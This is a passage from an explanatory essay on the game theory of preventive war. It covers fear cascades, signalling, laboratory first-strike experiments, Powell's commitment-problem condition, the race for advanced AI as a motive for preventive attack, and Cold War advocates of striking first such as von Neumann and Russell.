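The fear keeps spreading only if there are enough players at each stage to frighten the next ones. A player with a cost of 0.25 attacks only if the chance of being attacked is above one half, so more than half of players must have costs below 0.25. In the example, 51.5 per cent do. The most reluctant player, with a cost of 0.299, has to be 99 per cent sure of being attacked before attacking.

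If costs instead range from 0.198 to 0.5, the process stops almost at once, with about 1 per cent of players attacking. Two-thirds of players would never attack, and only 17 per cent have costs below 0.25. Even if the top of the range rises only from 0.299 to 0.31, about 9 per cent of players would never attack, and the share who do attack falls from 100 per cent to 17 per cent.

Other changes make the trap worse. If costs run from 0.1999 to 0.25, only one player in 500 is a determined aggressor, but so many security-seekers have costs just above 0.2 that everyone attacks after nine rounds. A gap in the range, however, can stop the fear from spreading. Suppose 2 per cent of players are aggressors and everyone else has a cost above 0.25. The aggressors raise the limit to 0.202, but no one else has a cost that low, so the rest can keep the peace if they expect each other to. Khan (2017), in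 *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, makes a related point about an earlier model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, in which players come in a few distinct types and the fear does not spread. Governments cannot measure a rival's reluctance this precisely, so the model is better evidence that mutual fear can cause a war than that it will in any particular case.

The full cascade also takes seventy rounds of reasoning. Like backward induction, it depends on common knowledge of rationality, and the last round requires 69 layers of the players' beliefs about each other. If players stop after three rounds, only about 6 per cent attack. A little doubt also weakens the argument. If both sides know that one opponent in twenty will wait whatever happens, the cascade stops with about a 32 per cent chance of attack.

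But people can reach the same decision with less reasoning. A player who starts by guessing that the other side is as likely to attack as not will attack if the cost of doing so is below 0.25, as it is for about half the players in the example. A player who starts by assuming that the other side will attack will do so immediately. People can also learn from experience. Khan describes an experiment by Antonio Cabrales and others on a related game of uncertain payoffs, in which behaviour matched the theoretical prediction after 50 periods, apparently through learning. States cannot repeat a war 50 times to learn from it, so the more plausible danger is that they begin from suspicion.

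### Reassurance that costs something

When each side doubts the other's intentions, a peaceful state would like to prove that its own are good, but its military preparations tend to have the opposite effect. In a *security dilemma*, the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, and they respond in kind. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) illustrates this with the Russian mobilisation of July 1914. Germany planned to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise, so Russia's mobilisation triggered a German attack on France, even though Russia had told Germany that it was not the target.

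Kydd answered that a peaceful state can do something that an aggressor would be unwilling to imitate. Baliga and Sjöström add such a move to their model. Before deciding whether to attack, each player openly chooses whether to mobilise, and a player who has not mobilised cannot attack. A security-seeker who does not mobilise removes the other side's fear, but if the other side is a determined aggressor, it will attack its defenceless neighbour.

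When aggressors are rare, that risk is worth taking. With the first set of costs above, under which everyone would otherwise attack, about 97 per cent of players stand down. The chance of war falls from certainty to about 4 per cent, and almost all of the remaining wars involve a determined aggressor. The few security-seekers who mobilise will attack only if they see that the other side has mobilised too. This result depends on each side being able to see that the other has given up the means to attack. If a state could secretly keep a few missiles ready, its standing down would not reassure the other side.

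States may also start with less at stake, as they can in the first round of Kydd's later two-round model. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested this model with 321 people, mostly undergraduates. In the second round, a "benign" player earned $1 from mutual cooperation, 67 cents from exploiting a cooperator, 33 cents from mutual defection and nothing from being exploited. A "hostile" player instead earned $1 from exploiting a cooperator and 67 cents from mutual cooperation, with the other payoffs unchanged. Players knew their own type and the odds that their partner was benign.

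Cooperating in the first round is a convincing signal only if that round's stakes, relative to the second's, are in the right range. Suppose the odds that the partner is benign are one in three. If the first round is worth less than two-thirds of the second, a hostile player gains by cooperating at first to exploit a trusting partner later. If it is worth more than twice the second, a benign player does better not to risk cooperating. Between those limits, benign players should cooperate and hostile ones defect, so each player learns whether the other is benign or hostile. Kydd concluded that such a range exists however low the initial trust is.

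The experiment supports the reasoning but not his optimism. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Benign players sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest, so cooperation was a more informative signal when more was at stake. But when the chance of a benign partner was only one in three, pairs of benign players still failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Yoder and Haynes see some support for "offensive realists", scholars who think states have to assume the worst about each other. That seems fair as a description of how people behave, but it does not show that rational states have no alternative.

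Kydd also argued that tragic wars between two security-seekers should be only a small share of conflicts, which would fit the rarity of pre-emptive wars. This makes sense if players are either committed aggressors or security-seekers who all share one threshold. If security-seekers attack only when at least half of their opponents are aggressors, at most a quarter of the resulting wars can be between two security-seekers. That limit doesn't hold in the cascade, where a few aggressors can frighten security-seekers with a range of thresholds into attacking.

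Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, give another reason for doubt. In their model, two sides meet repeatedly and sometimes mistake a peaceful act for a hostile one. If A does not know that B has made this mistake, A will see B's response as unprovoked aggression, and their beliefs about each other will diverge. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that tragic conflict can remain quite likely even as mistakes become vanishingly rare. A hotline might help more than better radar, since the problem is that A does not know what B thinks it saw.

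### When talk is enough

Talk might achieve nothing, because every player wants the other to wait, even a player who is planning to attack. An aggressor will therefore send whatever message a peaceful player would send, and nobody should believe it. Robert Aumann made a similar argument about the stag hunt in 1990.

Baliga and Sjöström found a way round this problem in 2004. Such messages are *cheap talk*: sending them doesn't directly affect anyone's payoffs or commit anyone to an action. But players differ in how much they want to know what the other will do. A determined aggressor doesn't care, because attacking is its best choice whatever the other does, while a wary security-seeker cares a great deal and will send a tough message if that makes the other's behaviour predictable. Baliga and Sjöström describe an equilibrium in which players fall into three groups.

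- **Very tough** players, who include all the determined aggressors, send a friendly message and then attack.
- **Fairly tough** players send a tough message.
- **Peaceable** players send a friendly message and wait if they receive one.

If both messages are tough, both players wait, because each now knows that the other is not a determined aggressor. If one is tough and the other friendly, both attack. If both are friendly, peaceable players wait, at the risk of facing a very tough player.

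This arrangement works because of an odd feature: two tough messages lead to peace. This removes the fairly tough players from the group that sends friendly messages. In the original cascade, fear spread through those players from the aggressors to the most reluctant players, so without them it cannot spread as far. When determined aggressors are rare enough and gain little enough from a surprise attack, talk can make peace almost certain.

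It does less well in the worked example, where surprise is valuable. With costs from 0.198 to 0.299, an equilibrium of this kind exists, but it raises the chance of peace from zero to only about 28 per cent. Roughly a quarter of players send a friendly message and attack, most of them security-seekers too nervous to wait. Visibly standing down would bring peace about 96 per cent of the time.

Talk fails completely under other assumptions. Avidit Acharya and Kristopher Ramsay showed this in 2013 with a model in which each player receives a private, imperfect signal about circumstances that affect both. Baliga and Sjöström consider the result consistent with their own work, in which talk cannot bring peace if every security-seeker has a low cost of attacking, because nobody is then reluctant enough to risk trusting a friendly message. Acharya and Ramsay's result has been used to argue for offensive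 realism, but Yoder and Haynes point out that it allows the players only cheap talk. It therefore leaves open whether costly signals would work.

Talk seems to help people avoid conflict in laboratory experiments. Khan tested a simplified version of the cascade in which, without messages, the only equilibrium was for everyone to choose the aggressive action. Fewer people chose it when they could exchange messages first. Baliga and Sjöström had also argued that a third party could use talk to provoke a conflict. When Khan added an outsider who recommended an action, aggressive choices rose in some versions of the experiment, but none of the increases was statistically significant.

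### First strikes in the laboratory

Several experiments have given people a chance to attack someone who has no material reason to attack them. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced a game in which two strangers each see a red button on a screen. In the version used in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016), each player starts with 500 yen and keeps it if neither presses their button. The first to press pays 100 yen, and the other loses 400 yen and cannot strike back.

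Pressing the button never leaves anyone richer than peace would, so ordinary greed doesn't explain attacks. Some people might still press it out of spite, to end up ahead of the other player. To test this, Simunovic and colleagues had some participants face an opponent who had no button. Only one of those 26 people attacked, compared with almost half when both players had a button. A later experiment with 176 participants, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), also found that people attacked out of fear and not spite.

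Whether these attacks were mistakes depends on what the attackers expected. Against an opponent who presses, pressing is worth 250 yen on average if each player is equally likely to be first, and waiting is worth 100. Against an opponent who waits, pressing is worth 400 and waiting 500. Pressing therefore pays if the chance of being attacked is above 40 per cent. Mifune and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of individuals facing another individual did attack, so the players' fear of each other made the danger almost large enough to justify pressing. A person who guessed the danger correctly would have expected about the same payoff from either action.

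The same experiment compared individuals with groups of three, which had five minutes to discuss what to do. The researchers expected people to attack groups more often because groups seem more threatening. But individuals attacked groups about as often as they attacked other individuals, and groups attacked other groups at a similar rate. Groups attacked individuals about twice as often. One explanation is that a lone attacker could cost the group 1,200 yen in total while risking only 400. Another is that the groups wrongly expected a frightened individual to shoot first. With 50 observations in each condition, the experiment cannot show which is right, but both explanations suggest that being stronger does not necessarily make people feel safe.

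Fear can have more effect when the threat lasts longer. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs of players earn money over many rounds. In any round, either player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all previous earnings and most future ones and could no longer retaliate. Abbink and colleagues report that up to 80 per cent of participants in that experiment struck, although they gained no money by it. Abbink and de Haan found no sign of pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, and found that mutual trust could considerably reduce hostility.

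The stakes are again too small for these percentages to indicate how often governments would attack. But the experiments show that people will pay to disarm someone who has given them no cause for alarm, merely because that person could hurt them.

In a later experiment, Abbink and colleagues let players build up weapons over 12 rounds. Each player could spend one Australian dollar a round on a "rocket" and pay $1.50 to strike the other. A player with more rockets could disable the opponent safely, but a strike between players with equal numbers disabled both, much as it would between two states with a second-strike capability. Striking brought no direct profit, so players interested only in money should have bought no rockets and attacked nobody.

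Players struck much less often when they could not see how many rockets their opponent had, because they could not tell whether an attack would succeed. Hiding this information did not significantly reduce spending on rockets, though. Players also struck less often when they had to bargain with each other to earn their money, since a strike ended the bargaining.

Unequal strength posed the greatest danger. In one version of the game, one player started half a rocket ahead. Because players could buy only whole rockets, and only one a round, the two could never be exactly equal, and one side could always strike without destroying itself. Strike rates rose dramatically. The stronger player could have stayed ahead by matching each purchase, but that would have meant paying for rockets round after round, while a single strike removed both the expense and the fear of attack.

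## Shifting power: why a declining side may attack now

A declining state may attack even if it knows how reluctant its rival is to attack, because the rival will soon be strong enough to demand better terms and no promise it makes now can prevent that. In the cascade of fear, by contrast, each side attacks because it cannot tell how reluctant the other is.

### Fearon's puzzle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon tested the usual explanations for war against the fact that war is wasteful. An explanation is incomplete if it shows only that a leader expected the gains from war to exceed the losses, because a bargain could still have left both sides better off.

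The usual account of preventive war, that a declining state attacks now because the rising one might attack it later, did not explain why the two states fail to reach a bargain they both prefer to war. The rising state does not want a war while it is weak, and it could offer concessions to avoid one. And if bargains better than war will still exist once it is strong, the declining state has no obvious reason to expect an attack later.

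Fearon proposed two main explanations for why rational states go to war. One is that states have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. A weak state can get a better deal by passing for a strong one, so a strong state cannot prove its strength just by announcing it, and its rival may offer too little. The other is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. He thought that a prize nobody can divide, such as a throne, might also cause a war, but found this explanation less convincing.

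Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that a dispute over an indivisible prize is another commitment problem. If A had a 60 per cent chance of winning the throne by war, the two sides could draw lots at the same odds and avoid the destruction. The obstacle is that the loser could reject the result and fight anyway.

Powell also doubts that private information explains wars that begin after the facts have become clear. Britain made larger and larger concessions in the 1930s while it was unsure what Hitler wanted. It became surer after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and less willing to settle as it learned more. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Powell cites Fearon's similar observation about long civil wars. After a few years, both sides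 usually have an accurate idea of each other's strength and resolve, yet they go on fighting.

### A bargain that both prefer and neither can keep

Suppose two states share a prize that yields benefits worth 1 every year. With a discount factor of 0.95, the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, today. The winner of a war would take the whole prize permanently, but the war would destroy 20 per cent of its value, leaving 16. The rising state, R, has a 0.3 chance of winning a war this year and a 0.7 chance from next year onwards. The declining state, D, therefore has a 0.7 chance this year and a 0.3 chance from next year onwards. Both states know all of this.

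| | Value of fighting this year | Value of fighting next year, as of next year |
|---|---|---|
| **Declining state (D)** | 0.7 × 16 = 11.2 | 0.3 × 16 = 4.8 |
| **Rising state (R)** | 0.3 × 16 = 4.8 | 0.7 × 16 = 11.2 |

If D waits, the most it can receive this year is the whole prize, worth 1. Next year R could get 11.2 by fighting, so it will accept no deal worth less. That leaves D at most 8.8 of the 20 then available, which is worth 8.36 today. Whatever R promises now, waiting is therefore worth at most 9.36 to D, less than the 11.2 it can expect from attacking now.

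A permanent 60–40 split would give D 12 and R 8, which is better for both than the 11.2 and 4.8 they would get from war. But next year R could either keep the deal, still worth 8, or fight for 11.2. It would therefore demand at least 56 per cent of the prize, and D, by then much weaker, would do better to give way than to fight. Giving D more at the start doesn't solve the problem. Even if R gave up everything this year, D would need about 10.7 from next year onwards to do as well as by attacking. That would leave R with 9.3, less than the 11.2 it could get by fighting, so R would break that deal too.

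This answers Fearon's question about why a declining state should fear the future. If D waited, the two states would probably stay at peace, but on terms worse for D than a war fought now, so D has reason to fear the future even if it does not expect an attack.

### Powell's condition

The same steps give a general rule. Let *B* be the value of the whole stream, and let *M* be what a state can secure by fighting. D attacks if what it can secure now is more than the most that R can credibly leave it:

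*M*<sub>D</sub>(now) > 1 + δ[*B* − *M*<sub>R</sub>(next year)]

Since *B* equals this year's 1 plus δ*B*, the right-hand side is the same as *B* − δ*M*<sub>R</sub>(next year). Rearranging and subtracting *M*<sub>R</sub>(now) from both sides gives Powell's condition:

δ*M*<sub>R</sub>(next year) − *M*<sub>R</sub>(now) > *B* − [*M*<sub>R</sub>(now) + *M*<sub>D</sub>(now)]

The left-hand side is the growth in what the rising state can secure by force, and the right-hand side is the surplus from peace, the value that a war would destroy. In the example, the growth is 10.64 − 4.8 = 5.84 and the surplus is 20 − 16 = 4, so D attacks. For very patient states, the condition reduces to Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in R's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys 20 per cent of the prize, a sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough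 to make D attack.

Patience makes an attack more likely here, although it helps to keep the peace in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the discount factor in the example were below about 0.79, D would accept the whole prize this year and a weaker position later. D is more patient than that, so nothing R can hand over now makes up for what D would lose in later years.

### First strikes, strategic ground and the cost of arms

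Powell shows that a first-strike advantage can cause war in the same way. Suppose two evenly matched states each have a 65 per cent chance of winning if they attack first. If fighting destroys 20 per cent of the prize, attacking first is worth 52 per cent of it (0.65 × 0.8), and no division can give both sides that much. If attacking first raised the chance of winning only to 60 per cent, it would be worth 48 per cent, and an even split would satisfy both. Powell treats the first-strike advantage as a kind of shift in power, because a state that chooses to negotiate gives its opponent the chance to strike first. A pre-emptive attack can therefore make sense even when each side knows the other's preferences and neither is in long-term decline.

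Power can also shift because of the bargain itself. Some territory has military value, as the Golan Heights did in 1967 and the Czechoslovak borderlands in 1938, so a state that gives it up will be weaker in the next negotiation. Fearon showed in 1996 that such a state need not fight at once to prevent further concessions if each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. The stronger state can then take a little at a time, always stopping just short of the point at which its rival would fight. A mountain pass or a river can upset this process, because gaining a small piece of ground there may change the odds abruptly. But when Powell assumed that war always destroys a fixed share of the prize, he found that the jump had to be large to cause war, again 25 percentage points if that share is 20 per cent. He considers jumps of that size less plausible.

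States may also attack to escape the cost of deterring each other. Players in Abbink and colleagues' experiment had a similar option, since they could strike once instead of buying rockets every round. Suppose two equal states split a prize evenly, but each must spend 12 per cent of it on arms every year. Peace then leaves each with 38 per cent, while war is worth 40 per cent on average, provided the winner can then disarm. Powell quotes President Eisenhower worrying in 1953 that the cost of permanent deterrence might drive the United States to war.

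All these calculations treat a state as a single decision-maker. Powell adds a case in which a government starts a war because victory would help it stay in office, even though the war is bad for its country. The opposition would also gain from peace, and could in principle compensate the government for the risk of losing power. But once the opposition was in office, it would have no reason to do so.

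### Small, slow and chosen shifts

The numbers in the worked example were chosen to produce a war, and modest changes to them would prevent it. D would not attack if R's chance of winning rose from 0.3 to 0.55 instead of 0.7, or if war destroyed 27 per cent of the prize instead of 20.

Slowing the shift helps less than Powell's condition suggests, because the condition only compares one year with the next, while D can add up small losses over several years. Suppose R's chance of winning rises to 0.7 in equal yearly steps, and R gives D the whole prize until it reaches 0.7.

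| Years until R's chance reaches 0.7 | Most that D can get by waiting | D's payoff from attacking now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.36 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 10.40 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 10.88 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 11.33 | 11.2 |

A bargain becomes possible only when the rise takes five years, and R must then give up nearly everything in each of those years. A slow shift is safer because it leaves time for these concessions, but few governments seem likely to make them.

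So far, the shift in power has been outside the two states' control, like a difference in economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts come from military investment, which a state chooses. When its rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace prevails. In the worked example, suppose R's chances will improve only if it starts a weapons programme in full view of D. The 60–40 deal gives R 8, while starting the programme would provoke an attack that leaves it with 4.8. R therefore does not start the programme, and the deal that was impossible before now holds without outside enforcement.

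The problem returns if R can arm in secret. R would then get 0.4 this year and could secure 11.2 from next year, worth about 11 in total. Debs and Monteiro find that a state in this position may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rival finds out, and that the rival, knowing this, may strike without conclusive evidence of arming. The rival may therefore attack a state that is not arming. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had, fits this pattern. A state in R's position that was not arming would gain a great deal from inspections that its rival trusted.

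The few laboratory tests of the theory broadly support it. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) studied a game in which two players repeatedly divide a resource while their bargaining strength changes. The model predicts more waste when the players are more likely to meet again, because a longer future makes the commitment problem worse, and the experiments supported this. *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (2017) reports two experiments on changes in bargaining power, in which people rejected offers as the theory predicts.

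People can also be more reliable than the theory assumes. In the experiment in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, participants often avoided conflict by sticking to the result of a non-binding settlement procedure. Powell's two claimants to a throne might therefore be able to settle their dispute by drawing lots. But the experiment is not good evidence that a government would honour an old agreement once it could take several times as much by force.

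### The race for advanced AI

Several writers argue that the race to build advanced AI gives states a motive for preventive attack. They have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or superintelligence, which would greatly exceed it. If the first state to build such a system suddenly became much more powerful, its rivals would be in D's position. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's two explanations and concludes that both add to a significant risk of war before any state reaches superintelligence, especially commitment problems. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that American promises to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure rivals such as Russia.

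A common version of this argument ends in deterrence rather than war. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks it into three claims: China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China will therefore sabotage American projects or threaten to, and the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. This resembles Debs and Monteiro's peaceful case, in which the threat of attack deters a programme that everyone can see. Deterrence fails if the leading state believes that it can finish in secret or that its rival is bluffing.

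*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines the danger more systematically, using three scenarios. The research organisation RAND published a version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the study's four key variables in the newsletter *Import AI 430*. Most of them have a counterpart in the worked example.

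- The expected shift in the balance of power corresponds to the jump from 0.3 to 0.7.
- The effectiveness of preventive action is total in the example, where war settles everything. A raid on data centres might delay a rival by only a year or two.
- The cost of preventive action corresponds to the 20 per cent that war destroys.
- The last variable is whether conflict seems inevitable, including the prospect that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger. The example takes for granted that R will use its new strength.

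Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Pressure to attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the change will be rapid and the first state's lead will last. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. Given the variables, a possible reason is that a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and can use it in the attack, so success may look easier and more certain. A state trying to stop a rival must rely on a forecast, and the rival may have spare data centres.

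### Would AI really shift the balance?

Fearon himself thinks the fear is overstated. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI would not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. North Korea has 7 per cent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and enormous economic growth in a rival would not change that. AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence only if it made possible a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence.

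Fearon doubts that AGI would let a state destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in a first strike or block retaliation with a missile shield. A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of steps must go right in an operation nobody can rehearse, and the defender can add decoys or disconnect its control systems from outside networks. A missile shield would encourage enemies to smuggle bombs in or hide them offshore. He also expects delays between the design of a weapon by an AI system and its use, because somebody has to build the factories and reorganise the armed forces. He accepts that AGI might weaken existing second-strike forces for a time, and he worries more about leaders who fear each other's first strike during a crisis than about a planned attack.

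Powell's condition partly supports Fearon. If war would destroy at least half the prize, whether fought now or later, no shift in power is large enough to make an attack worthwhile. Even a state that went from certain defeat to certain victory would gain at most half the prize, while avoiding war saves at least half. Nuclear war would presumably destroy much more than half.

That result depends on war remaining just as destructive next year, and the pessimists fear that AI will let one side fight with little damage to itself. Suppose two equal nuclear powers would lose 85 per cent of the prize in a war today, leaving each with 1.5 on average. If one of them could take everything next year without suffering any damage, the other could get at most 1 by waiting, so it would do better to attack now. Fearon and the pessimists therefore disagree mainly about whether AI could remove the threat of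 retaliation.

The declining state would also need to be nearly certain that the breakthrough was coming. If it now receives half the prize and would keep receiving half without the breakthrough, waiting is better unless the chance of the breakthrough is above about 90 per cent. Doubt about the technology is therefore a strong reason not to start a nuclear war, but a much weaker reason not to try a limited attack that would do the attacker little harm. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller lists cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination among the possible preventive actions. A government that expects such an attack to remain secret has little reason to fear retaliation, although an attack small enough to hide may also achieve less. The greater danger may be that limited sabotage escalates.

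Mueller stresses that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. A government that expects a disarming strike might attack preventively even if such a strike is technically impossible. Clark points out that this creates a problem for anyone advising governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become seems plainly right, but leaders who believe it may be readier to attack. Mueller also warns against assuming that China would want to stop an American AGI project. China might prefer to wait for the United States to develop AGI, then copy the technology and put it to better use.

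Secrecy makes misjudgement more likely. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same volume that military and civilian AI are so closely integrated, and often so similar, that verifying limits on AI would mean intruding deeply into a state's military and economic secrets. If they are right, a race for AI is closer to Debs and Monteiro's dangerous case of hidden investment than to their peaceful one.

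### Restraint, resilience and their limits

The United States might try to persuade its rivals that they would survive its success in developing powerful AI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how it could commit itself not to use such AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could do so easily. They acknowledge that this is difficult, because a commitment made today has to hold in a future where other states constrain the United States far less. Costs that seem large now may look trivial beside the gains from dominance or the wealth that AI has created. Intentions can also change if a new government takes office or if overwhelming power alters the existing government's aims.

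Public promises normally work because breaking them would hurt the leader who made them. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country appeared to benefit. An aggressive government could also behave well for years while it waited for its chance. Kydd argues that peaceful states can prove their intentions, but the signals he describes work only if the early stakes are large enough compared with the later ones. Few early sacrifices would be large enough if the later prize were lasting dominance.

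Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", measures that would make the feared attack difficult or impossible. In Powell's condition, such a measure reduces what the rising state can secure by force. Such guarantees are more promising than reassurance about motives, because the rival does not have to predict who will be in power. But the stronger mechanisms they discuss depend partly on technology that does not yet exist. More immediate options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide AI models' behaviour, and using hardware to block certain AI capabilities.

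Patell and Guest think the United States would struggle to commit credibly to restraint if it were certain to be the only country to gain decisive power, though a combination of policy and technical breakthroughs might make it possible. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, where a rival may doubt that decisive power is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy others. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case a commitment might need to last only until then. Restraint doesn't have to remove the rival's fear completely, as long as it makes attacking look like a worse bet than waiting.

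Other proposals try to make preventive attacks fail. RAND's paper recommends dispersed and hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that a few strikes could not stop a project. RAND's separate "AGI Rideout" strategy would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance instead of threatening preventive war.

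Mueller points out that a country cannot both protect its AI projects from attack as fully as possible and leave them exposed to reassure its rivals. Sharing technology might reduce suspicion, but it would tend to make those rivals more capable. Protection takes time to build, and a rival that sees the work under way may think it is losing its last chance to attack. Hardening data centres could therefore provoke the attack it was meant to guard against, unless the state can first persuade its rival that life after the race will be tolerable.

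## The Cold War case for striking first

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. Few people expected its monopoly to last, so it was in the position of a declining state. Several influential Americans and Britons concluded that it should threaten or attack the Soviet Union while it could. The United States never attacked, and scholars still disagree about whether game theory can explain why.

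In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime atomic bomb project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would not let any unfriendly country make nuclear weapons, and would destroy its capacity to make them before the work had gone far enough to be a threat. Field collects many similar proposals. In 1948 William Laurence, the science correspondent of the *New York Times*, wanted to make the Soviets choose between closing their atomic plants and nuclear war. Winston Churchill favoured threatening to destroy those plants unless Soviet forces left East Germany. In August 1950 the US navy secretary, Francis Matthews, argued in a speech that the United States should become the first "aggressor for peace".

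Major General Orvil Anderson lectured officers at the Air War College on the advantages of an atomic attack. When a reporter asked about the lectures, Anderson replied, "I don't advocate preventive war, I advocate the shedding of illusions." Time's *The Five Nests* quotes his reason, that the United States and the Soviet Union were already at war.

Such advice also reached the White House. In 1953 a committee under the retired general James Doolittle recommended giving the Soviet Union two years to come to terms or risk nuclear war. A year later, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the government to consider "deliberately precipitating war". President Eisenhower rejected both.

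### Von Neumann's remark

John von Neumann was the bluntest advocate of striking first. He reportedly said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" and, if the plan was for five o'clock today, why not one o'clock? Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, traces the quotation from William Poundstone's book *Prisoner's Dilemma*, through an earlier biography, to Blair's *Passing of a Great Mind* (1957), an obituary that *Life* magazine printed on 25 February 1957. A review of Poundstone's book in *American Heritage* instead has *Life* quoting the words in 1950, the year to which the obituary dates the remark. The obituary names nobody who heard it, so the evidence is a second-hand report published seven years later, after von Neumann's death.

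The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so if the remark does come from 1950, von Neumann wanted to attack a country that already had the bomb. Blair adds that von Neumann had held similar views since the end of the Second World War, when he urged the United States to build more powerful weapons and use them before the Soviets had any. His reasons were partly political. He thought that the world had become too small for independent nations, that world government was inevitable, and that it could not come while Soviet communism dominated half the globe. He also believed that war with the Russians was certain to come sooner or later.

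None of this mentions the prisoner's dilemma, which Flood and Dresher devised only in 1950. Believing that war was inevitable was enough to make an early war look attractive. Von Neumann seems to have kept that belief even after he lost any hope of winning. Field cites the philosopher Hilary Putnam's recollection that von Neumann, near death, was "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it.

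### Russell's threat

Writers often cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons, alongside von Neumann as an advocate of preventive war. The *American Heritage* review quotes him as writing in 1945 that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world. The quotation omits the most important words with an ellipsis. In the full letter, *BR to Gamel Brenan, 1 Sept. 1945*, Russell calls such a war "a thing which I should not dream of advocating" and predicts that it will not happen.

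Russell did advocate threatening the Soviet Union with war. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Russell wanted the countries that favoured control to form an alliance and threaten war unless the Soviets joined and accepted inspection. In *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, Russell (1948) wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." He thought war would be worthwhile even if a Soviet invasion left Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries".

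In November 1948 Russell told an audience at Westminster School in London that there were three possibilities if Soviet policy did not change. The West could fight before the Soviets had the bomb, fight a far more destructive war afterwards, or submit. He ruled out submission and said the choice between the other two seemed clear to him. Nigel Lawson, a pupil at the school who later became Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, remembered this as a call for a nuclear strike. Blitz objects that Lawson forgot the condition that Soviet policy did not change. He says Lawson also forgot a fourth possibility, which Russell had mentioned earlier and preferred, that Western strength would persuade the Soviets not to fight.

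Russell's later statements confused the matter. In the 1950s he called the story that he had supported preventive war a Communist invention. But when a BBC interviewer put the story to him in 1959, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it," as The Spectator (1996) recounts. He explained that he had wanted to put great pressure on the Soviets, and that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. That May he published a letter acknowledging that his earlier denial was mistaken, according to The Spectator's *Philosophic doubt* (1970). Blitz thinks he conceded too much, because he had denied urging an attack and was now admitting that he had urged a threat.

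The distinction is real because a threat can lead either to an agreement, which Russell ranked as the best outcome, or to an early war, while an immediate attack leads only to the early war. Anyone who shares Russell's ranking should therefore threaten first, unless the warning would give the enemy too much time to prepare. Von Neumann's "why not today" leaves no room for an agreement. But Andrew Bone, who has edited Russell's papers, argues that threatening the Soviets was always close to supporting a strike if they refused. That is hard to dispute for May 1948, when Russell expected them to refuse.

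### Field's case that restraint was irrational

Field believes that von Neumann reasoned correctly from the usual assumptions of game theory, and that the long peace therefore shows the assumptions to be wrong. On this view, attack is the dominant strategy if leaders care only about their own side's survival and material interests, and if an attack has some chance of destroying the enemy's weapons or its will to use them. It is better to hit first if the enemy is about to attack, and if the enemy is going to wait, an attack removes the danger for good. The military balance hardly matters, because the stronger side should strike while it can crush its rival, and the weaker side should strike before it loses its weapons.

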